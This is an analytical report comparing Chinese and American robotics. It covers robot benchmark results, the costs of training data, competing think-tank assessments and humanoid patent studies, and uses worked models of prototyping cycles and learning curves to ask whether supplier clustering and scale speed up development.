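For a third test, *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven academic institutions compare pairs of models on real robot arms, and converted the results into ratings like those of chess players. In June 2026 Spirit v1.6, from the Hangzhou startup Spirit AI, took first place with 1,924 points against 1,881 for Nvidia's best model, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 43-point lead would be expected to win about 56 percent of comparisons, which is close to a tie.

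Spirit's rating was also uncertain. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on a robotics blog, reports that RoboArena's organisers labelled the rating as based on few comparisons. They had added such labels after some teams volunteered to evaluate models but did not finish their assigned comparisons. According to the post, no model leads every ranking.

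GPT-6-Astra, which OpenAI did not build specifically for robots, has since overtaken the specialised models on most simulated tests. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, it succeeded 15.6 percent of the time without studying any demonstrations, compared with 6.9 percent for a version of π0.5 trained on them. Success rose to 54.2 percent in the best arrangement, in which GPT-6-Astra studied the demonstrations and then approved or corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed.

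On real robots, GPT-6-Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It was also slow. On Unitree's G1, a single attempt to handle an object took over an hour, about 90 percent of which was spent on the model's reasoning. Neither country has a clear lead in specialised models, but the strongest general model is American. That model can control Chinese hardware, so a company can benefit from it without building good robots.

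### Whether more robots mean better models

Many people in the industry expect China's lead in numbers to become a lead in software. The reasoning, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university, is that large-scale deployment generates the data developers need to improve the next generation. Gan told Rai that the US has "no advantage at all" in collecting such data, because China can organise workers and machines on a large scale.

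But a robot at work does not necessarily produce useful training data. A dancing robot repeats a script, and one that moves the same box all day produces thousands of nearly identical recordings. A person guiding a robot through varied tasks produces better data, and in China this happens mainly in training centres. The Economist reports that these centres may have received up to 70 percent, or about 13,000, of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026. If so, Smart Analytics Global's estimate for industrial and commercial uses must include training centres.

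About four-fifths of the centres have state backing. Many of the robots are therefore publicly funded to collect data, rather than collecting it while they earn money for a customer.

The data is expensive. At a coffee-making station in a Wuhan centre, eight hours of work produce three usable hours of recordings, according to The Economist. An HSBC analyst puts the cost of this training at 500 to 700 yuan an hour:

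- Cost of a shift: 8 hours × 500–700 yuan = 4,000–5,600 yuan
- Cost per usable hour: 4,000–5,600 yuan ÷ 3 ≈ 1,300–1,900 yuan, or about $200–280

A robot able to do many everyday tasks will require 100 million hours of training, according to one estimate in The Economist. A fleet of 13,000 robots, each producing three usable hours a day for 300 days a year, would collect about 12 million hours annually and take more than eight years to reach that total. A fleet of this size could still make a large difference, because the leading companies had only about 500,000 hours in August 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs analyst quoted by Rai.

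The companies that make the robots don't necessarily own the data. In Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, the local government funds a centre that uses UBTech robots and plans to sell the recordings to other robot companies. Resale could benefit the whole industry, but only if recordings from one robot help train another with different hands and cameras. When Tech Buzz China asked about this, the attitude was that someone could solve the problem later.

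Training on simulation and human video could make the number of robots less important. Robots already learn to walk mostly in simulation. Simulation is less reliable for teaching them to handle objects, because it has to reproduce friction, bending and contact accurately. To make the human videos, people wear cameras and sensor gloves while doing ordinary tasks. The Chinese online retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of human activity within two years, and American companies pay workers in India, Vietnam and other low-wage countries for similar recordings. The Economist considers this material far less useful than robot data, because human limbs move differently from robot limbs and workers must label each movement.

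The models tested so far show no clear link between the number of robots a company ships and the quality of its software. AgiBot shipped more humanoids than any other company in the first half of 2026, yet its 2025 model, GO-1, succeeded in only 0.5 percent of RoboDojo's simulated attempts. π0.5, also from 2025, succeeded in 6.9 percent, although its developer, Physical Intelligence, does not mass-produce robots. The robotics blog attributes π0.5's lasting success partly to tens of thousands of hours of high-quality data from real robots. Such data helps, but a company can collect it without selling thousands of humanoids. But GO-1 predates AgiBot's largest shipments, so a newer model could still benefit from them.

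### Software or hardware as the bottleneck

People operating RoboDojo's arms by remote control completed every task, while the best AI model succeeded 12.8 percent of the time on the same robots. This is the clearest evidence that software is holding robots back, because it shows that the motors and grippers were good enough for those tasks. The operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, and they may also have had a better view than the robot's cameras provided, so part of the gap could be due to sensing.

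Unitree is known for its hardware, but Rai reports that it pledged nearly half the proceeds of its $610 million stock market listing to developing AI models.

The argument that hardware limits robots is stronger when they need fingers or have to work for a long time. RoboDojo's tests were short and used simple grippers. In the GPT-6-Astra tests, finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps and the hand reached 62°C, which interrupted the attempt. Another robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers. Touch sensors also wear out, and without reliable touch, even a robot with a much better model would have trouble feeling whether a plug is fully in its socket.

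Software is therefore the main limit on short tasks with simple grippers, while hands and durability also limit delicate work and full shifts. A dense supply chain helps more with hands and durability than with software. A nearby workshop might replace a broken finger joint within a day, but people in Liuzhou still spend 200 to 300 hours demonstrating each new task. Cheap robots make it easier to fill a training centre, which is an advantage of scale rather than speed.

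## Why analysts disagree on who is ahead

China sells the most robots, but the strongest general AI model for controlling them is American, and Japanese and European companies make the most precise factory arms. Analysts who accept all of this can still name different leaders because they disagree about which strength matters most. Many also want a particular policy or sell into the market they are judging.

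### The main assessments

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, gives the firmest verdict, concluding in *The Robot Deficit* that China holds a "decisive lead" in robotics for advanced manufacturing. It puts the United States narrowly ahead in innovation but well behind in industrial capacity, markets, talent and "national leverage", which covers government strategy, alliances and control of scarce supplies.

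ITIF agrees that the US is losing, but on narrower evidence. It judges humanoid makers almost entirely by units sold, reasoning that costs fall and quality improves as production grows, so latecomers struggle to catch up. ITIF offers no data on costs or quality at different volumes to support this argument about scale. It also repeats its earlier claim that many Chinese robots are "80 percent as good as the best foreign ones" and much cheaper, without explaining what the percentage measures.

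Grant-Chapman and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) assess adoption, production and innovation separately instead of giving a single verdict. Chinese factories adopt robots in very large numbers. Chinese companies supply most of the home market, and China's share of the world's industrial robot exports rose from 5.9 percent in 2020 to 16.7 percent in 2024. The CSIS team is more cautious about innovation, describing China's leading humanoid makers as "years away at best from true autonomy".

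They cite China's outdated robot density of 470 as evidence of an American "automation gap", but the corrected figure of 166, which they give elsewhere, is lower than the US figure.

MERICS considers Chinese hardware strong but held back by weak software and poor precision. At the January 2026 Consumer Electronics Show, more than half the exhibitors in the humanoid section were Chinese, while Nvidia presented new AI models and simulation tools for robots. MERICS thinks this division of labour could shape the world economy for decades.

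The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress, doubts that an American lead in software would be enough. Its researchers argue in *Two Loops* (2026) that robots working in Chinese factories produce specialised data, which could give China an advantage even if American models keep scoring higher on benchmarks. Open AI models, which anyone can download, help China by making AI cheaper to use in more factories. Michael Kuiken, the commission's vice-chair, told Reuters that the gap in deployment was already compounding (*China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*).

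Jeff Burnstein of A3 also puts China ahead. Zhang reports that Burnstein called the evolution of China's industry "pretty amazing" at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. Burnstein mostly cited government planning, which could explain a lead but is not a measure of who is ahead.

### How SCSP reaches its verdict

*The Tech Scorecard Methodology* explains how SCSP scores both countries in five categories. Analysts choose metrics for each category based on how mature the technology is. For an emerging technology they might count research papers, and for an established one they might compare market shares. They give each metric a high, medium or low weight, depending on how well experts think it distinguishes the leader. They then score both countries on every metric from 1 (negligible) to 5 (sets the global benchmark), note which country the trend favours, and add up the weighted scores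 to find the leader in each category.

A narrow lead can depend on the weights. Suppose experts score the US 5 for robot AI models, 3 for precision parts and 3 for patents, and score China 3, 4 and 5. These scores are invented, as are the weights of 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. If patents always have a low weight, the results are:

- Models high, parts medium: US (5×3 + 3×2 + 3×1) ÷ 6 = 4.0; China (3×3 + 4×2 + 5×1) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.7
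- Parts high, models medium: US (5×2 + 3×3 + 3×1) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.7; China (3×2 + 4×3 + 5×1) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.8

SCSP's innovation score involves a similar choice. The American lead comes mainly from vision-language-action models and simulation. SCSP credits China with rapid progress in precision gears and motors, and with recently filing five times as many humanoid patents as the US. Experts who gave more weight to parts and patents could put China ahead.

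China's overall lead is more secure because it leads the other four categories. But these mostly measure an industry's size and the effort behind it, not how well the robots work. On talent, SCSP compares about 100 new Chinese robotics degree programmes with a projected 2.4 million unfilled American manufacturing jobs. But a shortage of factory workers doesn't show a shortage of robot engineers, and it could even encourage companies to buy robots. SCSP also says that the US still attracts the top 1 percent of researchers.

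SCSP's national leverage category counts having a strategy as part of being ahead. A strategy may help cause a lead, while output and installations are results. Because SCSP's overall verdict combines both, readers can't use it to test whether the strategy worked.

Experts use judgment rather than a formula to choose the final label from "US lead", "contested" and "China lead", considering how many categories each country leads and by how much. A "US lead" requires a decisive advantage in both current capability and future trajectory, while a "China lead" requires either a dominant market position or superior technology, so China could earn its label on market position alone.

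SCSP's scorecard provides evidence about China's scale but almost none about fast prototyping, because none of the example metrics SCSP publishes measures how often companies redesign their machines.

### The interests of those who judge

According to The Robot Report, SCSP had already recommended a national robotics strategy to the Trump administration to give the American industry "strategic independence". SCSP then marked the US down in its scorecard for lacking one. ITIF also wants a national strategy. Both organisations may be right, but a finding that the US is far behind supports the policy that each already favoured.

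Companies have a more direct interest. At a House hearing in March 2026, witnesses including executives from Boston Dynamics and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, recommended action against Chinese robot makers. *US sounds alarm over China’s humanoid robots amid security concerns* (The Star, 2026) reports that the recommendations included a possible ban on federal agencies buying certain Chinese robots. Boston Dynamics makes four-legged robots that compete with Unitree's, so it would benefit from a ban. One submission in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) says the US is "not currently in the race" in robotics. This claim is hard to reconcile even with SCSP's scorecard, which puts the US ahead in innovation.

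Advocates also repeat the same evidence. Robbins (2026), who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, testified to another House committee in April and cited the March testimony, an ITIF report and a news story about Counterpoint's humanoid count. Grant-Chapman and colleagues take their estimate of Chinese parts costs from SemiAnalysis, itself an advocate in this debate. Several reports that agree may therefore contain only one or two independent measurements.

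Chinese companies also have reasons to look strong, since many leading humanoid makers planned to sell shares to the public in 2026. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids are only half as efficient as people, a remark that is more believable because it could put off investors and customers.

Academic researchers have less at stake commercially. Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura, writing for the engineering body IEEE's robotics society in Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026), also describe China as building on its vast manufacturing base. The economist Susan Helper's *Written Testimony* (2026) to the April hearing focused more on whether robots could help American manufacturers with labour shortages and weak competitiveness. By that standard, a country could do well with imported robots.

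### What patents show

LexisNexis, a legal and patent information company, analysed more than 26,000 patent families related to humanoid robots. A patent family is a group of patents that protect one invention, often in several countries. The patents cover how robots interact with objects and people, how their bodies work, and how they plan and control movement. LexisNexis assigns each family to the country where its inventors worked, even if the owner has its headquarters elsewhere.

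LexisNexis's quality score, called Competitive Impact, combines how much later inventions build on the patented one with how widely the owner has protected it. Each patent family is compared with the average in its field, so a family that scores 3 is three times as important as the average one. A country's total strength is the sum of its families' scores.

LexisNexis gives the most complete figures for patents on humanoid bodies, which cover features such as two-legged walking and jointed limbs. Annual filings grew slowly for almost a decade, then much faster from 2023. The last column of the table below shows each country's share of total patent strength divided by its share of patent families at the end of 2025.

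| Inventors' location | Share of families | Share of total strength | Strength per family (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 73% | 63% | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 11% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Japan | 7% | 10% | 1.4 |
| US | 5% | 11% | 2.2 |

In the LexisNexis study, the average American patent family is about two and a half times as strong as the average Chinese one. But China has nearly 15 times as many families, so its total strength, which combines number and quality, is almost six times as high. The news service MLex (2026) summed up the study as showing that China leads on volume while American inventions outperform on quality, which is true of the average patent but doesn't reflect China's lead in total strength.

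The "quality" score here partly reflects where patent owners expect to sell or face competitors. A high score doesn't mean that an invention makes a robot work better. A Chinese company that patents an excellent joint design only in China will score lower than one that patents the same design in ten countries, though filing only in China could be sensible for a company whose customers are nearly all Chinese.

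Chinese patents may also be further from becoming products. Research institutions own 39 percent of China's patent families. Companies own 58 percent, compared with 86 percent of American families and 92 percent of Japanese ones.

Which companies lead can depend on which patents a study includes. PatSnap's *Humanoid Robots Patent Landscape 2026* covers 8,105 patent families and puts Sony and Honda first. National Law Review's *New PatentVest Pulse Report Reveals IP Gaps in Billion-Dollar Humanoid Robotics Startups* counts more than 11,000 held by large companies, including Sony and Honda. The ten strongest owners in the LexisNexis study include Fanuc, Alphabet and UBTech, but not Sony or Honda. Sony and Honda both built famous humanoids in the early 2000s, but neither is a leading seller today, so owning many patents does not necessarily lead to a successful product.

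LexisNexis also ranks humanoid startups. Six of its top ten are Chinese, with Fourier first, AgiBot second and Unitree fifth. Figure AI, the highest-ranked American company, is sixth. However, LexisNexis left out Tesla because it is publicly traded and Boston Dynamics because Hyundai owns it, so the ranking is a poor measure of the strength of American robotics as a whole. A company's nationality can also be ambiguous. Boston Dynamics' engineers work mainly in the US, but its owner is South Korean.

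The study omits AI learning models, cameras and other perception systems, batteries, compact actuators and manufacturing processes, because companies usually patent these as general technologies. These omissions probably make both countries look weaker than they are, the US in AI models and China in batteries and manufacturing. Companies may also keep manufacturing methods secret instead of patenting them. Patent counts therefore miss much of the practical know-how that dense supply chains are supposed to create.

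### Japan and Europe lead in precision

The US is a poor standard for judging China's factory robots. None of the world's ten largest industrial robot companies is headquartered there, and most robots in American factories come from Japan and Germany, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. They describe Japanese and European robots as more expensive but more reliable and precise. MERICS likewise reports that the Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's Fanuc dominate the high end of the market, while Chinese companies lead in cheaper and mid-range machines.

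The same order appears in components such as motors, reducers, screws and sensors. MERICS cites a ranking of overall competitiveness in these parts by ZY&YR Innovation Hub, which gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the US a C, although it is a Chinese organisation. The US is ahead of China, with an A, in computing, data processing and communication modules, and in modules such as robot hands. A single letter grade can hide large differences between parts.

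China has many more suppliers than its B might suggest. MERICS, drawing on Morgan Stanley, says China controls 63 percent of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid parts. A robot maker can benefit from this choice of suppliers but still need a Japanese or German screw for its most precise joint.

Chinese companies are catching up. SCSP says China is rapidly developing top-tier precision gears and motors, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that Chinese exporters are looking for customers in Japan itself. But export growth is weak evidence that Chinese robots are equally precise, because many buyers are choosing a cheaper robot for easier work. China still imports robots for chip factories, which suggests that the gap remains large where a tiny error can ruin an expensive product.

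### The case for each answer

**China is ahead.** A Chinese robot that does most of what a Japanese one does for much less money will win many customers, because most buyers don't need the best robot. In humanoids, China's lead is so large that other countries' markets depend on its robots. IDC estimates that American curbs on foreign robots could cut US humanoid revenue by 58 percent (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*).

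China also has strength beyond its best-known robot makers. In *China's tech Swiss Army knives*, Chan (2026) traces Honor's win in a robot half-marathon to its experience with liquid cooling in phones. Many rival teams cooled their robots with ice or liquid nitrogen. If phone and car companies can enter robotics this successfully, China's position doesn't depend on the survival of a few startups.

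The weakness of this argument is that it mostly concerns hardware and sales. A company can sell thousands of humanoids to training centres and stage shows before it has one that a factory would rely on.

**The two countries are level.** None of the assessments above says this outright, but the division of labour MERICS describes supports it. Many Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's computers and software, while the American humanoid market relies on Chinese machines. A useful robot needs both a good body and good software, and neither country clearly leads in both. Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China’s robotics advances* (2026) reports that lawmakers at the April hearing drew a similar contrast between American strength in AI and Chinese strength in robots.

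It may also be too early to name a leader. CSET's *Physical AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the combination of AI and robotics is so new that it has neither a shared name nor a mature set of technologies. The best current hardware could be poorly suited to future software. But this uncertainty applies mainly to AI-driven robots such as humanoids. Companies have been making industrial arms for decades, and the US is clearly behind China in that market.

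**China is behind.** If a robot's value lies in working without supervision, most of the machines counted in shipment figures can't yet do what customers want. Reuters' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) presents AI "brains" as the next contest, now that Chinese robots move well. Chinese makers are also weakest at the top of the industrial market, where customers pay extra for precision and reliability.

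The argument that China is behind depends on comparing it with several countries at once. The US leads in general AI models but makes few robots, while Japan and Europe make the best robot arms but don't lead in general AI models. China is behind the best foreign company in several areas without being behind any one country overall.

### What is left to dispute

Naming the measure settles much of the argument.

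| Measure | Who leads | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | China, in both industrial robots and humanoids | The exact number of humanoids sold |
| Price | China | Whether the cheapest robots do comparable work |
| Components | Japan in overall quality; China in number of humanoid suppliers | How soon Chinese parts can replace imported ones |
| Precision | Japan and Europe | How quickly China is catching up |
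| Autonomy | US in general AI models and robot computers; no clear leader in specialised models | Whether a larger fleet will produce better software |
| Research, judged by patents on humanoid bodies | China in number and total strength; US in average strength | Whether the patents lead to useful products |
| Profit | No clear leader in humanoids | Whether today's prices can support a lasting industry |

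SCSP and MERICS disagree much less in this table than their headlines suggest. Both see China as strong in manufacturing and the United States as strong in robot software. SCSP gives more weight to capacity and adoption, while MERICS gives more weight to what the machines still can't do.

China's price advantage is real, but price comparisons can overstate it. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more, and calls them comparable models. The G1 is much smaller than the other two, though, so its low price partly reflects its size.

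Profit is the least studied measure. SCSP's example metrics include investment, company size and market share, but not profit. MERICS describes Chinese humanoid companies as fighting a price war and burning money. It also cites a Guotai Securities estimate that a humanoid replacing 80,000 yuan of labour a year must cost no more than 160,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years. Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average.

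The largest real disagreement is about whether deploying more robots will improve their software. Grant-Chapman and colleagues say Chinese companies have a decisive lead in collecting data from robots at work, and USCC expects that data to become more valuable. The models tested so far show no clear sign of a benefit from it. If USCC is right, Chinese models should pull ahead in independent tests as China deploys more robots.

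Analysts also disagree about how much humanoids matter. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that factories may decide cheaper, simpler robots are good enough, which would make China's largest lead less valuable. They still expect Chinese companies to notice such a change and adapt faster than foreign ones, because fierce competition at home has taught them what sells. They support this with the number of competitors, but don't compare how quickly Chinese and foreign companies have changed their designs.

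## How nearby suppliers and repeated trials could speed development

The argument about speed depends on how long one build cycle takes. If the steps follow one another, its length is:

cycle time = design + wait for parts + assembly + test

Suppose two companies are developing the same robot leg. One gets custom parts from across town in two days, while the other waits 21 days for them. The companies are otherwise identical, and the numbers are invented.

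| | Nearby supplier | Distant supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 days | 3 days |
| Wait for parts | 2 days | 21 days |
| Assembly | 3 days | 3 days |
| Test | 4 days | 4 days |
| Whole cycle | 12 days | 31 days |
| Complete cycles in a year | 30 | 11 |
| Faults left if each cycle removes 10% of them | 4% | 31% |

Each cycle leaves 90 percent of the faults, so the last row shows the share remaining after all the cycles, 0.9^30 ≈ 0.04 and 0.9^11 ≈ 0.31. The company with the nearby supplier completes about 2.6 times as many cycles in the year and ends it with about a seventh as many faults.

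That advantage mostly disappears if testing is slow. If the durability test takes 60 days instead of four, the cycles last 68 and 87 days, so the slower cycle is only 1.3 times as long as the faster one, down from 2.6 times. The companies then complete five and four cycles in a year, with 59 and 66 percent of the faults remaining. Slow safety certification or AI training has the same effect.

Durability tests take a long time because many faults are rare. A fault that appears on average once every 1,000 hours has about a 9 percent chance of appearing in four days of non-stop testing on one robot, and a 76 percent chance in 60 days. Running 15 robots for four days provides the same number of test hours as running one for 60 days. Scale can therefore speed up development by making robots cheap enough to test many at once. But running more robots doesn't make any of them wear out sooner, so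 some faults, such as fatigue in the flexible cup of a strain-wave reducer, may still take months to appear.

The wait for a part depends on more than distance. The supplier has to make the part, often after finishing other customers' orders, so a busy workshop next door can take longer than a distant one with a free machine. A company far from its suppliers can also avoid some delays by keeping common parts in stock.

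### Why later trials usually achieve less

The assumption that every cycle removes 10 percent of the faults is a simplification. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes a similar cycle called "test, analyze, and fix". The first rounds usually improve reliability the most, because the most common faults appear first. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

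McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model in which progress slows in this way. A product has many parts, each with a cost. In each trial, engineers pick one part at random and try new versions of it and of every part that depends on it. They keep the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls. As the design improves, fewer random changes make it better. After many trials, the cost falls roughly in line with:

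cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of trials, d is the number of parts that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. Setting γ to 1 and comparing 30 trials with 11 gives:

- Each change affects one part: (30/11)^(−1) ≈ 0.37
- Each change affects three parts: (30/11)^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72

The faster company's product would cost 37 percent as much as the slower one's in the first case and 72 percent as much in the second. These figures are rough because the formula is accurate only after many trials. Still, extra trials reduce the cost much less here than in the example with a constant 10 percent.

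Humanoids probably resemble the second case more than the first. A heavier knee motor changes the load on the hip, the battery life and the robot's balance. Engineers can reduce such effects by building the robot from self-contained modules, so that they can replace one without redesigning the ones around it.

McNerney and colleagues also found that the parts that improve most slowly come to dominate the total cost. If the slowest to improve is an imported ball screw, quick delivery of the other parts helps little.

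### Ordering several versions at once

A company with slow deliveries can make up some of the lost time by ordering several versions together. But it then can't use the result of one test to design the next version, so it usually builds more prototypes. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) works out the cheapest balance between the two approaches, which shifts towards testing several versions together when tests are slow and one at a time when they are expensive.

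Suppose engineers have ten possible designs for a knee, each equally likely to be the best, and a test shows for certain whether a design is the right one. Each prototype costs $10,000 and each day of delay costs $1,000. These numbers are invented too. Minimising the total expected cost, as Loch and colleagues do, gives these plans:

| | 12-day cycle | 31-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in each round, until one succeeds | 4, then 3, 2 and 1 | 7, then 3 |
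| Average number of prototypes | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Average time | 24 days | 40 days |

The distant company now takes 1.7 times as long instead of 2.6, but spends about $14,000 on extra prototypes. This works only if the engineers can list the plausible designs in advance. If they have to see how one leg breaks before they can design a better one, they still have to wait for each result.

### Why suppliers gather in one place

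In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why companies in the same trade benefit from being near each other. Each affects a different part of the build cycle.

Startups near each other can share suppliers. A startup that needs a gear-grinding machine for one day a month can't justify buying one, but 20 such startups in the same district could keep a specialist's machine busy. Their combined demand could let each startup get its gears quickly, even if it makes few robots.

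The second is skilled labour. Workers and employers move to the same places because each has more choice there. A robot maker that can hire an experienced motor engineer within days should spend less time on design and assembly.

The third is know-how, which Marshall described as "in the air". People discuss a new idea, copy it and combine it with their own. This could make each cycle more productive without making it shorter. If shared know-how raised the proportion of faults removed per cycle from 10 to 15 percent, the company with 11 cycles a year would finish the year with 17 percent of its faults instead of 31 percent, a level that would take about six more cycles to reach at the 10 percent rate.

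Marshall also warned that a district that depends on one industry suffers badly when demand for its product falls. Shenzhen's suppliers have some protection because many also serve phone or drone makers.

Pisano and Shih (2009), in *Restoring American Competitiveness*, extended this reasoning to modern manufacturing. They used "industrial commons" to mean the research, engineering and manufacturing abilities that many companies draw on and none owns. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, so people pass it on face to face or take it with them when they change jobs, and most job changes are local.

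The authors, both at Harvard Business School, argue that a country can lose its industrial commons gradually. American computer companies began outsourcing circuit board assembly to Asia in the late 1980s. Their contractors then took over assembling whole computers, managing the supply of parts and doing the detailed engineering, and eventually designed and made virtually all Windows notebooks. The loss can also spread to other industries. Battery production had moved to Asia with consumer electronics, so General Motors had to go to South Korea for the battery in its Volt electric car. Humanoid robots use the same kind of cells, so their makers in Asia also benefit from having battery production nearby.

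Apple is a counterexample because it outsourced its manufacturing but kept a first-rate design team in the US by staying closely involved in choosing components. Pisano and Shih doubted in 2009 that Apple could keep doing this for long.

In a later article, *Does America Really Need Manufacturing?*, Pisano and Shih (2012) explained that being near a factory matters most when designers can't fully describe a product without knowing how the factory will make it, and when the manufacturing process is still changing quickly. Many chip designers can work far from the factory because they have written design rules for what it can make. Boeing could also work with distant suppliers until it replaced aluminium with carbon fibre in its 787 airliner. Engineers could no longer use the old rules to predict how stress would pass through the aircraft, and sections from Italy and Japan were difficult to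 assemble, which caused long delays.

By this reasoning, a soft touch sensor should benefit more from a nearby supplier than a standard actuator would, because a small change in how the factory moulds the sensor could alter its readings. The advantage of a dense supply chain should shrink if the industry settles on standard parts.

### How cost falls with the number made

The theory of scale starts from a different quantity, the number of units a company has made. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a regular proportion as output grew. Wright's law is usually written as:

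C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, as 1 − 2^(−b). McNerney and colleagues call a learning rate of 20 percent typical. At that rate, b is about 0.32 and the 200th unit costs 80 percent as much as the 100th.

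ITIF's figures for 2025 humanoid sales, 12,868 for the major Chinese firms and 450 for the leading American ones, make a simple test case. At an assumed learning rate of 20 percent:

- Ratio of output: 12,868 ÷ 450 ≈ 28.6
- Ratio of cost: 28.6^(−0.32) ≈ 0.34

If each country were a single company that learned from every robot it made, a Chinese humanoid would cost about a third as much as an American one. But Aigazine, a technology site, lists six companies behind the Chinese total. The table compares each of them with an American company that sold 150 robots, as Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each did by the same count.

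| Company | Humanoids in 2025 | Implied cost (American company = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 5,500 | 31% |
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 32% |
| UBTech | 1,000 | 54% |
| Leju Robotics | 500 | 68% |
| EngineAI | 400 | 73% |
| Fourier | 300 | 80% |

Dividing each country's output among its companies greatly reduces the advantage of the smaller Chinese firms, but not that of Unitree or AgiBot, because the American total is divided too.

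Know-how that leaks between companies narrows the gap for the large firms too. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that memory-chip makers learned about a third as much from a chip made by another company as from one of their own. It made no difference whether the other company was in the same country. If humanoid makers learned from one another in this way, each company's effective experience would be its own output plus a third of everyone else's:

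- American company: 150 + 13,168 ÷ 3 ≈ 4,500
- Unitree: 5,500 + 7,818 ÷ 3 ≈ 8,100

Unitree's cost would then be about 83 percent of the American company's, instead of 31 percent.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, also found strong learning across borders, but they attribute it partly to deliberate licensing, investment and cooperation. Companies can refuse these, so robot makers may learn less from foreign rivals than chipmakers did. Both papers still weaken Marshall's third reason, since a local cluster has less of an advantage when know-how crosses borders easily.

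The calculation has other weaknesses. It uses one year's sales, whereas Wright's law uses all the units ever made. It also assumes that the companies make similar machines and started at the same cost, although Unitree's robots are often smaller. Humanoids may also be too new for Wright's law to apply. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), such curves hold only once a technology is on the market, and costs may rise before then.

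Fast prototyping can also limit what a company learns from producing at scale. Workers get better at assembling a particular design, and some of that skill becomes useless when engineers replace the design. A company that sells 5,000 robots in ten versions may have learned less about assembly than one that sells 5,000 identical robots.

Even a close fit to Wright's law wouldn't prove that making more units lowered the cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law predicted best, but a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because output usually grows steadily over time.

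The law also doesn't separate the effect of scale from the effect of speed. McNerney and colleagues derive the same kind of curve from the number of trials instead of the number of units made. If companies try more changes as they make more robots, cost will fall as output rises, even if the trials cause all of the improvement. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, learning in chip factories comes from deliberate efforts to improve production, not automatically from volume.

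### When quick trials beat careful planning

Quick trials work best when failures do little damage, engineers can't predict what will go wrong, and each failure shows them what to change. This is true of a small humanoid learning to get up from the floor. Quick trials are less suitable for a large humanoid working beside people, because its first serious fault could injure someone.

The cost of a test largely determines how many are worth running. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, derive a simple rule for this:

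best number of tests = √(avoidable cost ÷ cost per test)

The avoidable cost is what the company would otherwise spend correcting problems later. Suppose it is $1 million and every test wrecks a robot. About 13 tests are worthwhile if a robot costs $5,900, the price of Unitree's cheapest humanoid, but only three if it costs $113,000, UBTech's average revenue per humanoid. Cheap hardware therefore encourages more trials, which is another way scale can speed development.

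When each test is expensive, it is better to remove faults before building anything. The National Research Council concluded that commercial companies had generally succeeded by designing reliability in from the start, while the US military had mostly failed by relying on long tests to correct unreliable designs. Half of the 52 major defence systems that the Pentagon's testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability targets. But weapons programmes have slow, costly tests and many separate organisations to coordinate, so their failures are weak evidence of what would happen at a startup that can rebuild a robot's leg in 12 days.

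Good simulation also weakens the case for nearby suppliers, because an engineer who can test a design on a computer doesn't have to wait for parts. Loch and colleagues noted in 1999 that simulation and rapid prototyping had already cut the time for some car tests to almost nothing. Simulation works better for walking than for handling objects, so nearby suppliers should matter more for work on robot hands than for work on gait.

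Copying can prevent the fastest company from profiting. Suppose a company improves its robot every 12 days and a rival can copy each version within 24. The rival is never more than two cycles behind. If each cycle removes 10 percent of the remaining faults, the rival's robot has at most about 23 percent more faults than the leader's. Pisano and Shih point out that a product's design is generally much easier to copy than the process for making it. A company that improves its production methods may therefore keep its lead longer than one that improves only its robot. A district where ideas spread quickly can also advance as a whole while few of its companies make money.

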